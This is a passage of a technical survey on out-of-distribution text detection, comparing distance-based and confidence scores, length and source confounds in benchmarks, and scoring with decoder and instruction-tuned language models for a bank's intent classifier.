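The table below collects results from different protocols, so rows are directly comparable only if they have the same source and datasets. Figures are AUROCs unless marked as the share of OOD texts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts.

| Method | Data needed | Far-OOD result | Near-OOD result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Labelled ID texts | 0.92, headlines against reviews | 0.74, unseen news categories | Baran and colleagues |
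| Energy | Labelled ID texts | 0.97, same test | 0.78, same test | Baran and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned RoBERTa | Labelled ID texts | 0.99, same test | 0.80, same test | Baran and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis to class means, fine-tuned RoBERTa | Labelled ID texts | – | 0.984, CLINC150 | Podolskiy and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen RoBERTa | Unlabelled ID texts | 1.9% accepted, 20 Newsgroups against IMDB | – | Uppaal and colleagues |
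| Single-mean Mahalanobis, frozen Qwen3-4B | Unlabelled ID texts | 0.951, SST against other corpora | 0.903, CLINC150 | Barkley and colleagues |
| ReSCOPED, frozen Qwen3-4B | Unlabelled ID texts | 0.949, same test | 0.900, same test | Barkley and colleagues |
| LUNAR, OpenAI embeddings | Unlabelled ID texts | – | 0.923, AGNews without world news | *NLP-ADBench* |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned GPT-2 | Unlabelled ID texts | – | 0.602, unseen news categories | Arora and colleagues |
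| Likelihood ratio, Llama 7B | Unlabelled ID texts | – | 0.917, CLINC150 | Zhang, Xiao and colleagues |
| AP-OOD | Unlabelled ID texts, plus outliers for tuning | 4.7% accepted, news summarisation | – | Hofmann and colleagues |

The most consistent result is that embedding-distance detectors outperform MSP when both use the same fine-tuned RoBERTa. Baran and colleagues found this for nearest neighbours on all their datasets, and Podolskiy and colleagues found it for Mahalanobis distance on all three of theirs. Perplexity outperforms MSP on some types of shift and does worse on others, and the same is true of frozen encoders compared with fine-tuned ones. The ranking among distance-based detectors varies with the dataset and backbone.

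Comparisons within single studies roughly show how much each choice matters on CLINC150. In Barkley and colleagues' tests, changing the detector moved the AUROC by at most 0.024, while replacing BERT with Qwen3-4B raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 0.112. In Ren and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning BERT on the intent labels raised it by 0.224, the largest of these effects. After fine-tuning, the choice of score matters less for AUROC, though it can still affect false alarms.

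On background shifts, by contrast, the choice of detection score can matter a great deal even with the same classifier. In Baran and colleagues' tests, replacing MSP with nearest neighbours raised the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92.

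## Checking that a detector is not measuring length or source

If the ID texts in a test are long and the OOD texts are short, a detector that responds only to length can get a high AUROC without recognising unfamiliar subjects. The same can happen when the two groups come from sources that format their text differently.

### A benchmark that a token count could pass

The clearest example is plain likelihood, which had an AUROC of 0.008 under Llama 7B with 20 Newsgroups as ID and SST-2 as OOD. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues traced this to length, because newsgroup posts are far longer than SST-2's film-review excerpts. Reversing a score changes its AUROC from A to 1 − A, so flagging the most probable texts as OOD would have given 0.992. Mistral 7B and Llama 13B gave almost the same AUROC (0.008 and 0.009), as expected if the cause lies in the data.

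The reversed score mostly detects short texts. On IMDB reviews, which are nearly as long as newsgroup posts, reversing the score would lower the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.245, so neither direction works for both datasets.

This makes the "near-perfect" results on far-OOD text less convincing. Counting tokens would probably score almost perfectly on SST-2, so the perfect scores of the frozen RoBERTa and the likelihood ratio there are little evidence that either recognises unfamiliar subjects.

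It doesn't follow that embedding distances measure length. Unlike a total likelihood, an embedding has the same number of dimensions however long the text is. Length also helps much less in the IMDB test, but the frozen RoBERTa that Uppaal and colleagues used still reached an AUROC of 0.988 with nearest neighbours and 0.990 with Mahalanobis distance. The detector must have used something other than length, though it could have been formatting instead of subject, since newsgroup posts often contain quoted replies and signatures, which film reviews lack.

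Direct evidence on whether text length affects embeddings is mixed. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes an experiment that cut the same 20,000 comments to lengths between 10 and 150 words. With BGE, a sentence encoder, the comments' overall similarity to one another rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as they got longer, although their authors and topics stayed the same. Longer comments also tended to lie closer to the collection's average direction, so a detector that uses cosine distance from that average would tend to score short texts as more anomalous. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports no strong correlation between length and any single component of a different encoder's embeddings. Many weak correlations can still add up to a noticeable change in distance, so builders should test each detector for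 dependence on length.

### Comparing texts of similar length

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, ran such a test on detectors that follow a text through a decoder's layers. The main detector uses nine features:

- Four describe how much the hidden states change direction between neighbouring layers.
- Two describe how the variation between tokens changes across layers.
- Two compare the outputs of the two parts of each layer, attention and the feed-forward network.
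- One measures how well the directions of two neighbouring early layers agree.

Saghir chose these from 21 candidates using labelled development data, then fitted a Mahalanobis distance on 200 to 250 ID texts per task. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B. The four tasks treat ordinary text as ID and toxic chatbot conversations, jailbreak prompts, hateful tweets or spam text messages as OOD. (A jailbreak prompt tries to talk a model out of its safety rules.)

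To control for length, Saghir sorted the texts in a task into about ten bins by token count and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin, skipping bins that lacked one class. Saghir then computed the AUROC on all the retained texts together and averaged it over five random draws.

The comparison included three existing methods, adapted to score inputs. Input-D²H combines the spread of a text's token vectors with the movement of its most-attended tokens between layers. CED-1C compares a text's embedding with those of selected ID texts. Input-TV is a version of trajectory volatility. The table gives AUROCs on the development data before and after matching:

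| OOD class | Input-D²H | CED-1C | Input-TV | Nine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam messages | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

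Spam messages were 2.3 times as long as legitimate ones. Matching the two classes by length reduced Input-D²H, which had looked like the best spam detector, almost to chance. It also raised Input-TV's score on spam from 0.528 to 0.805, which suggests that length can hide a useful signal. Matching changed little on the tweets, where the two classes already had the same average length.

Length may also have helped plain likelihood detect spam. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.960 on the same collection of text messages in Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' tests, but perplexity under Qwen3-0.6B scored only 0.298 in Saghir's length-matched comparison. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Qwen3-0.6B had not been fine-tuned on legitimate messages.

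### Why useful features can rank texts backwards

After matching, the nine-feature distance still had an AUROC below 0.5 on toxic conversations and hateful tweets, so it tended to rank the OOD texts as more ordinary than the ID ones. A moderator who read the highest-scoring tweets first would find fewer hateful ones than one who read tweets at random.

The nine features themselves were informative. Saghir trained a linear classifier on them using labelled development examples and tested it on new texts from the same sources. Its length-matched AUROC was 0.644 on hateful tweets and 0.656 on toxic conversations, compared with 0.444 and 0.457 for the distance computed from the same features.

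The explanation starts from an identity for the average squared distance between a group of points and a reference mean μ. Let ν be the group's own mean. Each deviation z − μ is the sum of (z − ν) and (ν − μ). Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations z − ν do. In one dimension, this leaves

average of (z − μ)² = (ν − μ)² + variance of the group

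The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the reference mean, and the second how widely the group spreads around its own centre. For Mahalanobis distance the identity is

average of (z − μ)ᵀ P (z − μ) = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC)

where P is the inverse of the reference covariance matrix, C is the group's own covariance matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries.

Suppose a single feature has these values, with the reference mean at 0:

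| | ID texts | OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance of the centre from 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average squared distance from 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

OOD texts are closer to 0 on average, even though their centre is farther from it. If both groups are Gaussian, ranking texts by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.41. A classifier trained on labelled texts could learn that OOD texts tend to have higher values, and ranking by the value itself gives 0.67.

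The hateful tweets show the same pattern. Compared with ordinary tweets in the held-out texts, their more distant centre added 0.38 to the average squared distance, but their tighter spread subtracted 2.08. With spam, both the centre and the spread added to the distance, so the detector correctly ranked spam as more distant.

Saghir does not identify why some OOD groups are so tight. The reason may be that ordinary text covers many subjects and styles, while a particular kind of OOD text covers few. A bank could have the same problem if its supported messages varied widely and nearly everyone who asked about share trading, an unsupported topic, used the same few words. The finding also matters for systems such as *Trust The Typical*, which treat harmful prompts as deviations from harmless ones.

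### Changing the spread

To test the explanation, Saghir moved the OOD points away from or towards their own centre until both groups had the same spread, keeping the centre and all the ID points fixed. In the one-feature example, this means doubling each OOD text's deviation from 0.5. The average squared distance becomes 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the AUROC rises from 0.41 to 0.54.

The table gives length-matched AUROCs on held-out texts. An additional test used Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments, with toxic comments as OOD.

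| OOD class | Original spread | Equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam messages | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Civil Comments, validation set | 0.478 | 0.542 |
| Civil Comments, test set | 0.467 | 0.488 |

Spread affects the ranking, but equalising it is not a general remedy. Equalising made spam harder to detect because spam's wide spread had been helping the detector. The changes for jailbreak prompts and the Civil Comments test set were small enough to be due to chance. After equalising, the OOD comments in the Civil Comments test set had the larger average squared distance, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5. This can happen because a few very distant texts can raise a group's average without changing how most pairs of texts rank.

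This adjustment would not work in a live system, because it requires knowing which texts are OOD. It also moves points in feature space without changing any text, so some of the new points may not match any text a person could write.

### Where the reversal appeared

The direction of the result did not depend much on the model. Saghir repeated the four development tasks on SmolLM2-360M, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. Across all five models, including the original, 19 of the 20 AUROCs fell on the same side of 0.5 as before, and the other was exactly 0.5.

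Two tests on new data also gave reversed rankings, with AUROC below 0.5. AUROC was 0.467 on the Civil Comments test set, with a 95% interval from 0.448 to 0.487. It was 0.435 for ironic tweets with other tweets as ID, while a classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.614. A nearest-neighbour distance on those features did no better, at 0.415. Rankings can also be reversed with ordinary embeddings. A nearest-neighbour detector on Qwen3-0.6B's last-layer embeddings scored 0.302 on held-out toxic conversations.

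Many other tasks showed no reversal. Spam and jailbreak prompts stayed above chance in the main tests, and so did five of ten additional datasets, including encyclopedia topics (0.792), prompt injections (0.711) and news topics (0.687). Results on the other five were too close to chance to say whether they were above or below it.

The intent tests are closest to the bank's problem. With texts matched by word count, the nearest-neighbour detector on ordinary embeddings had an AUROC of 0.921 on ROSTD, 0.806 on SNIPS, 0.668 on CLINC150 and 0.573 on BANKING77. Embedding distance can therefore work without relying on text length, but with this small frozen model it was barely better than chance at recognising unfamiliar banking intents.

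### What length matching costs

Matching discards data. It kept 91% of the hateful and ordinary tweets in the development set but only 30% of the text messages, which left 59 of each class. In the held-out jailbreak test, 18 texts per class remained, and the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.49 to 0.85.

Matching messages by length changes the population that the test describes. A matched result on spam applies only to the lengths that spam and legitimate messages share. If real spam is usually longer, a detector that relies on length may work well until spammers shorten their messages. A report should therefore give both the raw AUROC, which measures performance on current traffic, and the matched AUROC, which helps explain how the detector works.

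Another option is to cut texts to a common length. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) pairs each human-written continuation with a machine-written one and trims both to the length of the shorter. This keeps every pair, but trimming may remove the phrase that made a text OOD.

### Traces of the source

Formatting can identify a text's source even when length does not. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined datasets for telling human-written scientific text from machine-written text. This task is not OOD detection, but its test sets have the same weakness. In one set of abstracts, length alone had an AUROC of 0.503, while four formatting features, such as the rate of line breaks, reached 0.997. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files,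 while most of the machine-written ones were unbroken blocks of text.

Existing detectors relied on line breaks as a cue. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine-written abstracts to look like the human ones, without changing any words, one public detector reversed 42% to 58% of its correct decisions, beyond the effect of a control edit. The choice of encoder also matters. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose tokeniser preserves line breaks, had an F1 of 0.997 on the abstracts described above, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa, whose tokeniser discards them, scored 0.711. Comparing the two on raw text would therefore be a poor test of which one represents the content of abstracts better.

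Some traces of a text's source are harder to remove. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained linear classifiers on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B to identify which dataset a chatbot conversation came from, using only the user's messages. They deleted known markers, such as placeholders for people's names, then matched pairs of datasets on topic, type of request, number of turns and length. The classifiers were still right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

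A better safeguard is to collect both classes in the same way. Larson and colleagues used the same crowdsourcing method for CLINC150's supported and out-of-list queries. In Saghir's study, the harmless and jailbreak prompts came from different places, so even the matched AUROC of 0.850 may partly reflect the prompts' source.

Mistakes in building a test set can also reverse a score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a test that treated memos as OOD even though the model's training data and the detector's reference set both included them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, and it rose to 0.911 after memos were removed from both. A low AUROC can also mean that the task is hard. When posts about Mac hardware were the unfamiliar class in 20 Newsgroups, three unsupervised scores had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.60, even though the test had no such mistake.

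### A checklist for testing a detector

1. Fix the score's direction before looking at any OOD labels. If the AUROC is below 0.5, report it as it is. Choosing the sign afterwards shows only that the score separates the two groups, not that the detector works.
2. Score every text by its token count alone. An AUROC near 0 or 1 means that length separates the classes and the test cannot show what else a detector has learned.
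3. Repeat the evaluation on length-matched texts. Give the raw and matched AUROCs, the number of texts left in each class and an interval for the matched result.
4. Standardise line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and other formatting in both classes, and delete markers peculiar to one source. Then train a simple classifier on surface features such as punctuation and word length. If it still separates the classes, the test set probably needs more work.
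5. Add ID texts from the source of the OOD texts. If a bank's unsupported requests come from paid testers and its supported ones from customers, the testers should write some supported requests too. A detector that flags most of those is responding to the source.
6. Search the reference set for examples of the OOD classes. If a distance score still fails, train a labelled classifier on the same features. A good result from the classifier points to the scoring rule, and a poor one suggests that the features lack the information.
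7. Use OOD texts from several sources and report each result separately. If the detector trains on outliers, keep whole datasets out of training.

Testing on datasets absent from training can change the conclusion considerably. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on a language model's hidden states to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset for 96.6% of prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports larger drops for similar classifiers, whose accuracy was above 98% on familiar datasets and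 fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on others.

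## Applying the scores to decoders that generate a class label

A bank can also sort messages with a decoder that has no classification head, such as Llama. It puts the message in a prompt, and the model writes the name of an intent, such as "report fraud". The model still computes logits and hidden states, so the scores developed for classifiers need only small changes. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested these scores in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) on LLaMA, a family of decoders from 2023 with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

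### Converting the scores

Their conversion works as follows:

1. Put every text in the same template, which ends with a marker for the output. The next token is then the start of the label.
2. For MSP and energy, use only the model's outputs for the first token of each class name. LLaMA splits "positive" into "posi" and "tive", so "posi" stands for the whole class.
3. Reword class names that start with the same token. For example, "position" clashes with "positive", so it becomes "location".
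4. For distances, use the final-layer hidden state of the prompt's last token as the embedding. The model also predicts the label's first token from this state.

Energy is computed from the K first-token logits exactly as for a classifier. For MSP, the builder must choose whether to rescale the K first-token probabilities to add up to 1, because a decoder spreads its probability over the entire vocabulary. Suppose the first tokens of three intents get probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.03 for one message and 0.18, 0.01 and 0.006 for another. With rescaling, both messages have an MSP of 0.92. Without it, the values are 0.90 and 0.18, and the second message looks much more anomalous because the model gives most of its probability to words that start no known intent. Liu, Zhan and colleagues seem to use the unscaled probabilities. Fine-tuning probably makes the choice less important, since it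 teaches the model to write a known label after every prompt.

Scoring a label by its first token alone usually loses little information. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that once LLaMA had seen the label "subjective" in its prompt, it gave the second token, "ive", a probability of 0.9998 after "subject". The alternative is to sum the log-probabilities of all the label's tokens. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) does this and notes that choosing the most likely first token rarely gives a different label from choosing the most likely full label.

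A score computed from only the first token can miss uncertainty between labels that begin with the same word, such as "exchange_rate" and "exchange_via_app" in BANKING77. If the model gives "exchange" a probability of 0.8 and then splits it 70 to 30 between the two endings, the full labels have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.24, but a first-token score uses only the 0.8. To account for the split, the bank would have to rename one of the intents or score whole labels.

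### Frozen models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues first left the models unchanged. In the far-OOD tests, SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups was ID and the OOD texts came from other datasets. In the near-OOD tests, they took the 15 banking or 15 travel intents of CLINC150 and treated about half as ID and the rest as OOD. The cosine score is the distance to the closest reference text. The AUROCs for the smallest and largest models were:

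| ID texts | Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| SST-2 | 65B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.776 | 0.544 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7B | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.441 | 0.571 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.508 |
| Banking intents | 7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Banking intents | 65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
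| Travel intents | 7B | 0.895 | 0.887 | 0.584 | 0.637 |
| Travel intents | 65B | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 0.755 |

Both distances detected far-OOD text almost perfectly at every model size. This is unremarkable on 20 Newsgroups, where a frozen RoBERTa does as well and text length alone might separate the datasets. The improvement is clearer on SST-2, where the cosine detector accepted 0.6% of OOD texts with LLaMA-7B and 41.4% with RoBERTa-large when 95% of ID texts were accepted.

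MSP and energy did badly because the template doesn't list the labels, so a frozen model is unlikely to generate one. An energy AUROC of 0.368 means that OOD texts tended to get larger logits for the two sentiment words than film reviews did. MSP depends on how likely the two words are relative to each other, which may be why it worked better on reviews.

Nearly all the improvement in near-OOD detection came with the largest model. On banking intents, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.896, 0.905, 0.895 and 0.951 for the four models, from smallest to largest. The share of OOD queries accepted fell from 56.8% with the 7B model to 25.5% with the 65B model. CLINC150 has only 30 test queries per intent, or 450 per domain, too few to tell whether there is a threshold at 65 billion parameters. Barkley and colleagues found a steadier improvement with size on the full dataset, using frozen Qwen3 models.

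### Fine-tuning the model to write labels

Liu, Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with LoRA, computing the loss only on the label's tokens. They varied the number of training examples per class and gave the detectors a reference set with the same number per class.

| ID texts | Examples per class | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 53.5% | 0.500 | 0.954 | 0.664 | 0.716 |
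| SST-2 | 10 | 85.7% | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.771 | 0.896 |
| SST-2 | All | 97.6% | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Banking intents | 1 | 58.9% | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| Banking intents | 5 | 88.2% | 0.863 | 0.962 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Banking intents | 10 | 94.9% | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.902 | 0.919 |
| Banking intents | All | 97.3% | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.930 |

The energy score improved most, from 0.368 to 0.961 on SST-2 with all the training data. But it still accepted 18.9% of OOD texts in that setting, while both distance scores accepted 0.5% or less. On banking intents, the fine-tuned 7B model did slightly better than the frozen 65B model, so a bank with labelled messages may not need the larger model.

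Cosine distance worked with a single example per class. It reached 0.954 with only two film reviews as its reference set, even though the model's classifications were hardly better than guesses.

Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 0.500 in the same setting. When each class has only one example, that example is also the class mean, so every deviation from a class mean is zero. The shared covariance matrix is then all zeros, and with a pseudoinverse every new text gets a distance of zero. Shrinkage doesn't help, because the average variance it mixes in is also zero.

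With five or ten examples per class, shrinkage can help a great deal. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* tested it on RoBERTa fine-tuned with five examples per intent. Setting α to 0.1 raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.902 on SNIPS and from 0.851 to 0.944 on ROSTD. On CLINC150, where five examples per intent add up to 750 texts, the AUROC rose only from 0.943 to 0.948. Liu, Zhan and colleagues report no results with shrinkage, so part of cosine distance's lead in the middle rows may come from a poorly estimated covariance matrix.

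### Writing a label or adding a classification head

Developers can also fine-tune a decoder the way they usually fine-tune an encoder, by replacing its output layer with a classification head. Researchers call this discriminative fine-tuning, and they call training the model to write the label generative fine-tuning. Liu, Zhan and colleagues compared the two on SST-2. Every detector did better with generative fine-tuning, especially the distance-based ones, and performance degraded less as training continued. Overtraining could still harm MSP and energy.

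They attribute the difference to where the embeddings lie. Both fine-tuning methods split the ID texts into one cluster per class. Uppaal and colleagues found that in RoBERTa, OOD texts land in the gaps between these clusters, but after generative fine-tuning, OOD texts stayed clearly apart from them.

The output layer may be the reason. *GenCLS++* (2025) notes that a classification head starts from random weights, whereas writing a label matches what the model learned to do in pretraining. A new head's early errors can push the hidden states in arbitrary directions. In generative fine-tuning, the existing output layer can already produce "posi", so the hidden states need only move towards it. Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion is consistent with this explanation. But the comparison covers only one ID dataset, and nobody has tested the mechanism directly, for example by training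 the head alone before fine-tuning the rest of the decoder.

An earlier study shows how differently the scores can rank with a classification head. Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, added heads to GPT-2 models of several sizes and to GPT-J, which has about 6 billion parameters. They trained them with LoRA and used the last token's hidden state as the embedding. The OOD texts were CLINC150's out-of-list queries or held-out intents from BANKING77. The AUROCs were:

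| Decoder | CLINC150, energy | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | BANKING77, energy | BANKING77, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.958 | 0.776 | 0.913 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.976 | 0.824 | 0.928 | 0.780 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.924 |
| GPT-J | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.937 |

Energy beat Mahalanobis distance with every model, the opposite of what Liu, Zhan and colleagues found. Cho and colleagues suspect that the representation of a decoder's last token is good for predicting the next word but summarises the sentence poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis distance comes close to energy with GPT-2 large, which also uses the last token.

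They suggest combining the tokens differently, but averaging them is not clearly better than using the last one. In one of Xiao and Fan's tests on encyclopedia topics, with a version of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings, the average AUROC over ten detectors was 0.769 with the last token and 0.668 with the average of all tokens. With Llama 2, the two were almost equal (0.663 and 0.670). A builder can try both on held-out intents with little effort.

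### Does isotropy explain the results?

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to isotropy, the even spread of embeddings in all directions. They measured it by the average cosine similarity between pairs of sentences. A high average suggests that the embeddings crowd into a narrow cone. On CLINC150, the average was 0.473 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large. Later work has treated the explanation as settled. For example, Ganguly and colleagues say in *Trust The Typical* that isotropy transformed OOD detection.

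The evidence is only a correlation across two models, which also differ in size, training data and architecture. The study's results also count against a simple version of the claim, because with 20 Newsgroups as ID, cosine distance reached an AUROC of 0.998 in both the frozen RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B. Cosines can be nearly equal and still rank the texts correctly, as can MSPs that cluster near 1.

Average cosine is also a poor measure of isotropy. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a common vector μ and random variation with total variance σ². The average cosine is then roughly

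‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²)

If ‖μ‖² is 999 and σ² is 1, this gives an average cosine similarity of 0.999, even if the variation is equal in all directions. Subtracting μ from every embedding would lower the average to about 0 without changing the distance between any two embeddings. A few unusually large dimensions can also raise the average. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between tokens, so a high average may not reflect the space as a whole.

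IsoScore, another measure, captures how evenly the variance is distributed over the dimensions, and equals 1 when it is perfectly even. It can disagree with the average cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, reports an average cosine of 0.572 for the decoder Qwen2.5-7B and 0.954 for the smaller encoder RoBERTa-base, which makes Qwen look more isotropic. Qwen looks less isotropic by IsoScore, with 0.002 against 0.029 for RoBERTa. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine between words in Llama models also varies by layer. It jumps in the second layer, then falls, and rises again towards the last layers.

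Geometry can still affect how well cosine works. Parupudi compared cosine similarity with human judgements of sentence similarity, using nine encoders whose variance was concentrated in a few dimensions. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the average rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely changed how far cosine trailed other measures. The same experiment on OOD detection would be a better test of the isotropy explanation. If crowding explains RoBERTa's weaker performance, removing its dominant directions should bring it closer to LLaMA on near-OOD text.

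### Quantised models

Many builders run decoders in quantised form, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested this on the frozen LLaMA-7B with SST-2 as ID:

| Precision | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 16-bit | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.893 | 0.331 |
| 8-bit | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.228 |

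Reducing precision to 16 bits had almost no effect, but reducing it to 8 bits lowered every score on a test that had been easy. Newer quantisation methods may do less damage. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.998 for classifiers that detect false answers from the hidden states of 4-bit models. However, those classifiers train on labelled examples, so they can learn to ignore noise that would distort a simple distance score.

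Quantisation can also shift the scores. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that this may invalidate a threshold set at full precision. The bank should therefore fit and calibrate its detector on the quantised model that will handle customers' messages.

### Newer and instruction-tuned decoders

Liu, Zhan and colleagues used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Their results were similar with Llama 2, whose 7B version reached a cosine AUROC of 0.970 on banking intents after fine-tuning, and somewhat lower with OPT-6.7B (0.932). All of these models are now several generations old.

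The closest later test uses Llama 3 8B Instruct. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, gave it a prompt listing the known BANKING77 intents and a special label for anything else. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA to write the correct label, using only messages with known intents. They compared the labels it wrote with a detector on the last token's hidden state. For each intent k with mean c_k, this detector learns a matrix A_k and accepts an embedding z if

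‖A_k (z − c_k)‖ ≤ Δ_k

where Δ_k is the average distance of the intent's training messages from their mean. This is a Mahalanobis distance with a learned matrix in place of the inverse covariance. Training expands each boundary to take in known messages and contracts it away from artificial outliers, which are mixtures of embeddings from three different intents. The table gives F1 averaged over the known intents and the unknown class.

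| Method | 25% of intents known | 75% of intents known |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 writes the label, before fine-tuning | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 writes the label, after fine-tuning | 45.1 | 78.3 |
| Boundaries on Llama 3 states, before fine-tuning | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| Boundaries on Llama 3 states, after fine-tuning | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| Boundaries on fine-tuned BERT | 77.8 | 86.8 |

As with LLaMA, fine-tuning made the hidden states far more useful, but the much smaller BERT still did better. By contrast, Liu, Zhan and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa on banking intents (0.958 against 0.821 with Mahalanobis distance). The two studies differ in their prompts, datasets and training methods. F1 also counts confusions between known intents, so the low scores before fine-tuning may reflect poor classification as much as poor detection. Zou and colleagues suggest that the deepest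 layers of a large model harm detection, but they don't test earlier layers.

The option to answer "unknown" hardly helped the fine-tuned model when few intents were known. With 19 of the 77 intents known, it labelled 26.0% of test messages correctly. A model that classified every known message correctly and never used the unknown label would get 24.7%, so the fine-tuned model probably almost always chose a known intent. Its training data contained no messages labelled "unknown", and fine-tuning apparently trained it not to output that label. A bank that fine-tunes a decoder on its intents should include outliers labelled "unknown" in the training data or compute a separate score from the hidden states.

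First-token scores also depend on having a fixed list of labels. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that even on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities often misrepresent the answer an instruction-tuned model then writes. A builder should therefore check that the first-token prediction matches the written answer before relying on MSP or energy.

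## Applying the scores to instruction-following assistants

The bank could replace its intent classifier with an instruction-tuned assistant, a decoder trained further to follow requests in free text. Such a model has no list of intents or class logits. It will also write a good lasagne recipe, so the bank can't rely on poor answers to identify unsupported requests.

### Choosing a reference set without labels

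A current assistant's training data cover almost anything a customer might write, so a request can be OOD only relative to the deployment's own reference set. Without a list of intents to define that set, the bank has to decide what its assistant is for and collect a sample of the messages it wants the assistant to handle.

Published reference sets for generative models serve very different purposes. Ganguly and colleagues use ordinary harmless prompts, so a hateful tweet is OOD but a recipe request is ID. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the safe conversations from their safety classifier's training data. They concede that pretraining covers some of the failures they test, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in post-training, the stage that turns a base model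 into an assistant. Neither reference set would help the bank turn away recipe requests.

The builder also has to decide what counts as one text. A customer's message such as "yes, do the second one" can't be understood without the conversation before it. Ganguly's main tests score single prompts, while Feng's score whole conversations, including the assistant's replies. Reference texts and new texts should have the same form.

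If an outside provider returns only the assistant's text, the bank can still compute distances by running customers' messages through a separate encoder, as Ganguly and colleagues do.

### What next-token confidence measures

An intent classifier has a low MSP when it spreads probability over several intents, but an assistant's top next-token probability may be low because there are several ways to say the same thing.

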